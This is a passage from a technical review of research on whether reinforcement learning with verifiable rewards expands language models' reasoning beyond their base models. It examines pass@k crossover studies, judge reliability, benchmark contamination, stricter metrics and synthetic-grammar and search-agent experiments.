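Revision became much more common by the human labels but half as common by Qwen2.5-7B's, because Qwen2.5-7B marked revisions in many of the base model's sentences where the people marked none. The other judge, an open model from OpenAI, gave a result close to the human one.

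Cohen's kappa, a standard check, would not have exposed the problem. It measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, and these values give no reason to expect that one judge would reverse the trend. Kappa counts all disagreements equally, but here they were concentrated in the base model's sentences, and the weighting gave some of them a large effect.

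The sample was small, and the true value behind the human figure of 15.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. The result is still a reason for caution about every study that uses a model to track reflection during training, including those of Gandhi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, may be more reliable than Qwen2.5-7B, but a judge's errors can differ between checkpoints, so researchers would need to check its labels separately at the beginning and end of training. This problem affects the priming results less, because they also rely on Countdown scores, which a program can verify.

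### Base models that have already seen reasoning data

The Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait", but many newer base models do. Kou and colleagues found these rates on MATH-500:

| Base model | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 74.5% | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.6% | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.93 |
| MiMo-7B | 65.8% | 4.95 |

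The developers of MiMo-7B included reasoning data in its pretraining. The habits of the Qwen3.5 models suggest that they were pretrained on such data too, though a word count can't confirm it. Their accuracy also suggests this, since the 4B base model already scored slightly higher on these problems (89.6%) than its post-trained reasoning version (88.2%).

Reflection in these models is therefore weak evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text. Checkpoints from before mid-training are better evidence. Shah and colleagues tested such checkpoints of OLMo-2 and found that they could sometimes correct a planted error after the researchers supplied the word "wait". Even the finished OLMo-2 7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. This suggests that models develop some ability to correct mistakes before they start announcing them habitually.

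A base model that rarely produces "wait" may still have been trained on reasoning data. Kou and colleagues measured a rate of at most 0.03 in the Qwen3 base models, whose pretraining included additional reasoning data. To know what a base model has learned from, researchers need a description of its training data, and preferably checkpoints from before and after each change to that data.

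## Base models that overtake their trained versions when many answers are drawn

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with its trained version once both have enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 and found that, with tens or hundreds of answers per problem, base models solved more problems than their RLVR-trained versions.

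### The models, prompts and budgets

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the base models Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B and Llama-3.1-8B each with the version that Zeng and colleagues had trained by zero-RL. They also included Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained, and DAPO-32B, two other zero-RL models with strong results on AIME 2024. The test problems came from six sets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

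They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva (which has many physics questions), and 1,024 per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (another American competition). They used these answers to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number drawn, where pass@1 is the average accuracy.

The prompts had no worked examples, and each base model received the same prompt as its trained version. For Zeng and colleagues' models, this was a chat-style template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. Only the trained versions had been trained with that template. Liu and colleagues found that templates can greatly lower the scores of Qwen base models, so some of the trained models' lead at k = 1 may come from the prompt. This disadvantage makes it more surprising that the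 base models scored higher when many answers were drawn.

Yue and colleagues found similar results in programming and in mathematics with images. The starting models in those comparisons had already been post-trained, so the results are only weak evidence about base models.

### How average accuracy can rise while coverage falls

With one answer drawn per problem (k = 1), the trained models led on every benchmark. Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30% on AIME 2024. But the base models' scores rose faster as k grew, and overtook the trained models' when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9% at k = 128.

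Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers its chance of solving problem B from 2% to zero. The base model can then overtake the trained version when many answers are drawn for each problem.

| Model | Problem A, one answer | Problem B, one answer | Average, k = 1 | Average, k = 7 | Average, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 52% | 93% |
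| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training almost triples the average accuracy, yet the base model is ahead when seven or more answers are drawn. The base model can overtake the trained one even if training only makes the solution to problem B rarer. If training cut the chance of solving B from 2% to 0.02% per attempt, the trained model would find a correct answer within 100 attempts only about 2% of the time, compared with 87% for the base model.

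After training, there were more Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved almost every time and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, but also more that it never solved.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others. These are the results with GRPO:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
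|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the problems used for training. After step 150, the model gained only about 3 points of accuracy on new problems and lost more than 4 points of coverage.

The same experiment included five other training algorithms, and their results don't fit the paper's claim that base models consistently win at large k. On the new problems at k = 256, three of the six algorithms scored 69.2% to 69.7%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, all six scored above the base model, although it already scored 96.2%, so they could beat it by at most 3.8 points. GRPO's scores in this comparison come from step 150, so the base model may need more training of the other models, more samples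 or harder problems to overtake them.

### Whether the trained models' solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues claim that all of the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models, which is more than the curves alone can support. As part of their evidence, they list which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a section of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

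These sets are small. The models differ on only four AIME problems, and if chance alone had decided which model solved each one, the base model would have had a one in sixteen chance of solving all four. The near-complete overlap between the problems the two models solved is more informative, because a model that had learned many new methods should have solved some problems that its base model could not.

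Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers are under the base model. They sampled 16 answers from each model for two AIME problems and calculated the base model's perplexity on them. The trained model's answers had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's more typical answers, so they conclude that the base model could easily have produced these answers.

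However, perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a single improbable step. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and one decisive token has a probability of one in a million under the base model. Perplexity would be only about 1.4% higher than if that token were practically certain, but the base model would almost never take that step. The test therefore shows that the tokens in the trained model's answers are, on average, likely under the base model. It can't establish that the base model would find the same solutions in a realistic number of attempts, and two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning.

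Another measure, the sampling efficiency gap, is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. It shows how far training is from enabling the model to solve in one attempt everything the base model can solve in 256. Across the six algorithms, Yue and colleagues report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the new Omni-MATH problems, while the scores in their appendix imply 41 to 45. Either way, training left most of the potential gain unrealized. But the base model's pass@256 is a generous target, because it includes lucky guesses and assumes someone can pick out the right answer.

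The trained model's less varied output explains only part of its lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's answers, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Like Venhoff and colleagues' steering results, this fits the view that RLVR, unlike distillation, is limited by what a model already samples. It also shows that base models don't always overtake their trained versions at large k.

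### Reflective answers chosen by hand

To illustrate what base models can do, Yue and colleagues picked correct answers from 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME 2024 questions. They report that these answers tended to be long and reflective. One of the two they print is the solution about the residents' possessions, which reaches 73 through errors that cancel out. The other counts the ways to fill a small grid with digits, and goes straight from the equations to the correct answer, 45, without any expressed doubt or checking.

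Hand-picked examples give almost no information about how common reflection is. If only one answer in 500 contained reflection, 2,048 samples would still include about four such answers, enough to fill a page of examples. To measure how often it occurs, the researchers would have to label a random sample of answers.

### Lucky guesses and the correctness of the reasoning

The most obvious objection to pass@k in mathematics is that a model may reach the right number by luck. To address this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to GSM8K questions and also checked AIME 2024 after removing problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem without any working, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems.

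They then read all the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had seven such problems, one of which was unclear. Five of the other six had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with four out of six for the trained model. So at least some rare successes were more than guesses, and the base model's were no worse than the trained model's. But the numbers are very small, and the paper presents the solution that reaches 73 as an example of correct reasoning, so they may have missed errors in other solutions too.

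*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k. It uses the same formula but counts an answer as a success only if both the result and the chain of thought are correct. If 20 of 1,000 answers have the right result and only 5 of those have valid reasoning, only those 5 count as successes.

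Since nobody could read so many solutions, an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each one several times. Wen and colleagues calculated scores under three rules, requiring approval from at least one of these judgements, from a majority or from all of them. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, the trained version that Yue and colleagues had also used:

| Problems | Result with CoT-Pass@K |
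|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | The trained model leads at every K up to 1,024 |
| MATH-500 and AMC 2023 | The benefit of training is less apparent |
| Minerva | Training brings no improvement |

On ordinary pass@k, the base model had caught up with or passed the trained model, so the AIME result suggests that many of the correct answers the base model found only after many samples came from faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Even so, Yue and colleagues found the 9% lead for a 32B base model on Minerva, and the stricter measure does not show a clear advantage for training there.

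The measure depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand and found them reliable, but the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested accepted more than 90% of solutions with an altered number in the middle. Such mistakes add up over many samples. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem by luck 50 times, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each solution, at least one is accepted 92% of the time. These errors would help whichever model guesses more, so the true gap on AIME could be larger than the measured one. But a judge that rejects brief or untidy solutions would make the gap look too large, because base models often write less orderly answers.

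Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only the result. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right result, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The average reward is then

μ = p × α + (1 − p) × β

GRPO reinforces answers that score above this average. If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average is 0.41. Answers with correct reasoning score 0.49 above it on average, and the others score 0.21 below it, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The argument holds whenever α is greater than β.

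But this is an average over all kinds of incorrect reasoning. A faulty shortcut that always gives the right result would score 0.59 above the average and also become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning, and they saw signs of it in their own training run. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but their judge still found faulty reasoning in a substantial share of those answers.

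The argument is also compatible with sharpening. It explains why correct reasoning becomes more frequent if the model already samples it sometimes, but it does not cover reasoning that the model never samples.

### Asking for more than one success

Another response is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its answers. At τ = 0.2, a problem counts only if at least 20% of the model's answers to it are correct.

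They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all possible thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is spread evenly over success rates τ when k = 1 and concentrates near τ = 0 as k grows. At k = 256, more than 99% of it falls on success rates below 2%. The score at large k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve a problem at all, rather than how reliably it does so.

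Dragoi and colleagues illustrate this with a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the untrained model solved every one. On a harder version of the set, it also beat the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply once they required a success rate of just 2.5%. The table shows averages over five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems:

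| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

KL-Cov, a reinforcement learning variant designed to keep the model's answers varied, did best on all three measures, so training for accuracy does not have to reduce breadth. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been post-trained, so the experiment is more informative about the measure than about base models.

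A threshold helps a user who needs dependable answers, but it would remove the rare successes that matter for studying latent behaviour. A 2.5% threshold would exclude a model that solves a problem through sound reasoning in 1% of its answers, but admit a program that guesses uniformly among 30 values, which is right 3.3% of the time. To exclude guessing, the threshold has to be above the guessing rate for the particular problem, and even then the reasoning needs checking.

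### Problems that the model may have seen before

A base model could also solve a problem in one of many attempts because it remembers it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
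| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, then solved it correctly. When shown only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but 2% of those in LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models.

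This is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models saw many of these problems during pretraining, so their coverage on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 is an unreliable measure of reasoning. That exposure does not explain every case in which a base model overtook its trained version. The 7B Qwen models could complete almost none of the problems in Minerva, the benchmark on which the 32B base model had its 9% lead. Llama-3.1-8B also overtook its trained version, although it showed little sign of having memorised the problems. However, Wu and colleagues did not test the 32B model, and a model can learn from a problem without being able to recite it.

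Contamination is another possible explanation for the gains that Qwen models make with random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that the models could not have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. They also report that correct rewards took the model past its previous ceiling. In their MATH-500 experiments, they defined that ceiling as the model's pass@16 score, which allows far fewer answers than the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues drew.

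### Which crossings are statistically secure

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned an assumption shared by both sides of this debate, that the curves really cross. The scores at k = 100 and k = 101 come from the same answers and are almost perfectly correlated, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang's test gives both models the same problems and calculates the difference between their scores, with a margin of error that holds for the whole curve at once. A crossing counts only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

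Yang applied the test to nine public models, including four from Zeng and colleagues that Yue and colleagues had used. With the usual token limits, one model narrowly passed, but none did after a correction for running nine tests. The results show that a visible crossing can easily be noise, especially on a set as small as AIME. The crossings on Minerva and AIME could still be real, because Yang did not repeat those comparisons. Half of Yang's 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and the rest from a training set for another model.

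The token limit alone changed the verdict for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by RLVR from a small distilled reasoning model:

| Limit per answer | Starting model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not secure |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Secure |

The starting model ran out of tokens far more often than the trained one, so a short token limit exaggerated the benefit of training and, in this case, hid the fact that the starting model overtakes the trained one when many answers are drawn.

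In tests on 1,060 problems from outside DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two 1.5B models were clearly ahead of their starting models at small k and clearly behind at large k. One of them, DeepScaleR, was clearly ahead up to k = 10 and clearly behind from k = 61. Two 7B models were not clearly behind their starting models at any k up to 128. All four models had started from distilled models, so the most relevant result for base models comes from Yang's own training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 3,000 new problems, all four versions that Yang trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A version trained on example answers stayed ahead throughout.

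### What happens to individual problems

Yang also found that training lost coverage on some problems while raising the solve rate on others that had been equally difficult. The distilled 1.5B model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After further training, the resulting model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sharpening would seem to predict instead that training raises solve rates on the easier problems and lowers them on the hardest.

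On average, training helped with hard problems. The losses at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these problems, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Over 99% of its answers to them ended normally, so the token limit did not cause these failures. When Yang gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution and let it continue, it still failed on most of these problems. A model that had learned to check its work reliably should have recovered more often.

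Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, had suggested in October 2025 that such losses might be temporary. They calculated the average change that one training step makes to a token's logit:

change in v's logit = η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

Here π(v) is the token's probability, A(v) is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, η is the learning rate, and the sum covers all other tokens u. Because the whole expression is multiplied by π(v), a token that the model almost never samples gets almost no update, however high its reward.

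In one simulation, a model had three possible actions: a common one with a moderate reward, a common one with no reward, and a rare one with the highest reward. At first, the moderate action replaced the unrewarded one while the rare action stayed rare. Later, the moderate action became so common that its reward was about average. When the model then sampled the rare action, its higher reward stood out, and that action began to take over. On this account, coverage shrinks in the first stage and can grow again in the second if training continues long enough.

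The simulation depends on the rare action having a higher reward than the common one. In ordinary RLVR, all correct answers get the same reward, so if a model already solves a problem one way, training does little to shift it to another. Yao and colleagues argue that other parts of the algorithm can still treat correct answers differently. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage was still falling after 450 steps, so any second stage had not yet begun.

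Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with a variant, GRPO-N, that learns only from answers that score below the average of their group:

| Problems | Base, k = 1 | GRPO, k = 1 | Base, k = 256 | GRPO, k = 256 | GRPO-N, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40.4% | 60.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.6% | 22.6% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.4% | 9.2% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
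| MMLU-Pro | 28.1% | 40.1% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

At k = 256, the base model was ahead of the GRPO version only on MMLU-Pro. Because this test is multiple-choice, random guessing would also reach practically 100% in 256 attempts, so the base model's score is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The trained model's 90.6% is more interesting because it means the model chose wrong options on some questions in all 256 attempts, which fits Yang's finding about repeated wrong answers. On AIME 2024, the GRPO version led by only two problems.

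### The same narrowing in factual recall

The gap between a model and its trained version can narrow even when no reasoning is involved. In *Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026), Yang, Zang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions without a chain of thought. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

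After training, the models needed only one or two attempts to match what they had previously achieved with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially as the number of attempts approached 256, but the researchers do not report that the untrained versions overtook the trained ones. They conclude that training mostly made known facts easier to retrieve. Since all three models had already been through post-training, the result does not show how much a base model could recall.

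After training, the model used greedy decoding to correctly answer 6% to 13% of the test questions it had previously failed in all 128 attempts, although it had not trained on those facts. Because 128 failures do not rule out a small chance of success, the model could probably have answered some of these questions before training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only on questions with no correct answer in 128 attempts. These questions made up about 18% of the training data but produced about 83% of the improvement from training on the full set, because correct answers occasionally appeared during training and the algorithm reinforced them.

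## Tasks that base models did not solve at any budget tried

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, it should not help with problems that the model never solves. Several studies report problems that a model failed in every attempt before training and solved within a few attempts afterwards. The strength of this evidence depends on how well repeated failures show that the model could not solve a problem before training.

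### What zero successes can establish

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is compatible with K failures at 95% confidence. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as

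p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

which is close to 3/K when K is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% |

A model that fails 1,024 times may still solve the problem as often as about once in 340 attempts. This upper bound holds only for the prompt, sampler and token limit that the tester used. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, for example, solved hardly any of Yandex's problems until the prompt included a worked example.

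Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so any correct answer of finite length has some chance of appearing. Only a sampler that discards unlikely tokens, as top-k and top-p sampling do, can reduce that chance to zero.

A faulty answer checker can also give a model a score of zero on a problem it solved. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) describes seven ways in which checkers reject correct answers. In one of them, a model gives 20 and then corrects itself to 25, but the checker reads only the first boxed answer, so it would miss the self-correction that researchers want to measure.

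### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Nobody knows exactly what most language models' pretraining data contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar.

The grammar has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more longer strings. Suppose b expands into "dff", c into "ae" and a into "bc". A contraction does the reverse, replacing a string with its letter. The word "dffae" contracts to "a" in three steps: dffae → bae → bc → a. The model writes out the word before and after each step, so long solutions use many tokens.

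The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the later GRPO training, the model had to contract a long word to a target letter within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 if the steps were correctly formatted and connected and the last letter was right. The reward did not depend on whether each step obeyed the grammar, so the model could also get it by inventing rules.

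The researchers sorted problems into five difficulty buckets. In bucket 1, the shortest solution made of single contractions fits within 256 tokens. In bucket 2 it is one contraction too long, in bucket 3 two too long, and so on up to bucket 5. The table shows how many of the 16 test problems in each bucket the pretrained model solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | Bucket 1 | Bucket 2 | Bucket 3 | Bucket 4 | Bucket 5 |
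|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pretrained model failed all of its roughly 32,800 attempts at problems in buckets 4 and 5, which puts its average success rate on them below about 0.01% and makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. After reinforcement learning on buckets 1 to 3 only, the model solved problems from buckets 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

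### New steps made from old ones

Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step that the trained model wrote. Its solutions to the harder problems relied on two kinds of shortcut:

| Kind of step | Example | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Single contraction | dff → b | One rule of the grammar |
| Macro contraction | bae → a | ae → c, followed by bc → a |
| Parallel contraction | dffae → bc | dff → b and ae → c at the same time |

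The two shortcuts, macro and parallel contractions, did not appear as steps in the pretraining data, but both consist entirely of rules that did. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mainly of single contractions. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single ones by about step 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end of training, most macro contractions were ones the model had used at earlier checkpoints.

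The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful answers and discards the failures. This method improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and the model kept writing many invalid shortcuts. GRPO also learns from failed answers. For a group of G answers, of which n succeed, the direction in which it pushes the frequency of a given step depends on

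k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where k⁺ is the number of successful answers that contain the step and k⁻ is the number of failed answers that do. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the successful answers and copies the shortcut from one of them.

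Pretraining mattered too. When the pretraining data did not favour contractions, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues got much the same result with data in which contractions were more common but seldom followed one another. The model apparently needed to see runs of contractions in pretraining before later training could compress them into one step. That later training did more than make a finished solution more frequent, though it fell well short of inventing a method from nothing.

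However, the zeros depend heavily on the token limit. Every problem in buckets 4 and 5 can be solved using only single contractions, but that solution exceeds the limit and so counts as a failure. The researchers report no test with a longer limit. With one, the pretrained model would probably solve some of these problems, though not reliably, since it failed six of the 16 problems in bucket 1, whose solutions do fit. The sampler also kept only the five most probable tokens at each position during training. If the researchers used the same setting to test the pretrained model, some shortcuts may have been impossible to sample at any budget. The experiment is good evidence that the model lacked a usable short solution, but not that it lacked the knowledge to solve the problems.

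### The same test in a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained. The task was to simplify logical circuits. For example, "A xor (B xor B)" simplifies to A because "B xor B" is always false. The researchers replaced the names of the operations with unfamiliar symbols, fine-tuned the model to simplify one operation at a time, and then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

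The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit, but rarely solved problems with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the four harder buckets, out of 40 in each, within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro step, and an exact check found no invalid steps.

The model also extended its new strategy to a shortcut that its training had never required but that closely resembled the ones it had practised. It replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in 7 of the 9 circuits where this was possible. However, it never used a shortcut with a different structure, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with X, in 11 opportunities.

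A better prompt might have made a difference here. Abdulsalam and colleagues do not report asking the model to combine steps or showing it one example of a combined step. Their fine-tuning had taught the model to write one operation at a time, which may have suppressed shortcuts that the original Qwen3-4B would have used.

### Agents that search for information

Some questions need information that a model has to look up in stages. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent (a model that can use tools) must first find out who the director is. If it may search only once, drawing more answers does not replace the missing second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure success with two budgets:

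PASS@(k, T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

This is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run may use its tool up to T times. It is the usual pass@k formula, except that c_T is the number of successes among n runs with that limit on tool use.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, with a tool that returned one of ten paragraphs for each search. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another on example solutions to the same questions. The hardest category consisted of 100 two-stage questions like the one about the director. The results for up to five searches per run were:

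| Runs per question (k) | Before training | After GRPO | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% |

The agent trained with GRPO started slightly behind the original agent and finished 4 points ahead. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained agent learned to solve questions that the original could not solve at any sampling budget.

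The data do not support so strong a claim. The 4 points come from five questions that only the trained agent solved and one that only the original agent solved. If chance decided which agent solved each of the six, one of them would solve at least five about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times is also consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%, and the original agent's score was still rising with more runs, by almost 10 points between 16 and 64. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before the end of training scored 78%, only one point above the original agent.

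In all five questions, the original agent found the linking fact, such as the director's name, but failed to use it properly in the second search. The trained agent copied it directly into its next query. But Zhai and colleagues describe the change as "reweighting" strategies that the original agent already used, which fits sharpening better than it fits their conclusion.

The researchers tested only one prompt and one temperature, 0.7. The trained agent's searches were slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the original agent. A higher temperature might have given the original agent the same advantage, and the researchers list testing this among the most important remaining checks.

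Zhai and colleagues varied the number of searches allowed, and allowing more did not always help. On questions that compare two things, the original agent was right in 31.6% of single runs with up to two searches, but in only 18.6% with up to five. Their proof that a higher limit can never lower the score assumes that raising the limit does not affect runs that would have succeeded under the lower one. Their results suggest that this assumption does not hold. A tester who wants an agent's best performance therefore has to try several limits, including low ones.

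### Adding a teacher's solutions

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group fails, because all the rewards are the same. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain a success. The factual-recall experiments by Yang and colleagues show that these rare successes can still matter over a long training run, but progress may be slow.

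The curriculum method of Cai and colleagues gives the model some outside help with these problems. It has three stages, which they repeated three times for each model:

1. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem, using three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved only rarely or not at all, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. The teacher's instructions asked for a check about halfway through and an alternative method.
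3. They applied GRPO to problems in a chosen range of difficulty, hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every answer failed.

Cai and colleagues tested five models, and coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Although the paper calls all five "base models", only Qwen2.5-7B had had no post-training. Its coverage changed as follows:

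| Problems | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| MATH-500 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods, so these gains do not show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Cai and colleagues report no comparison with a model that received only the teacher's solutions. Wu and colleagues found that worked answers can widen coverage without reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked answers and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same dataset. With 256 attempts per problem on Minerva, the copy trained on worked answers gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the DAPO copy gained 12 and lost 34.

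The starting scores are a more serious concern. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts. With the same number of attempts, Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a much smaller DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. A short token limit or an unsuitable prompt could explain the low score, but Cai and colleagues don't report the limit or the prompt they tested with. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer within the token limit or to present it correctly.

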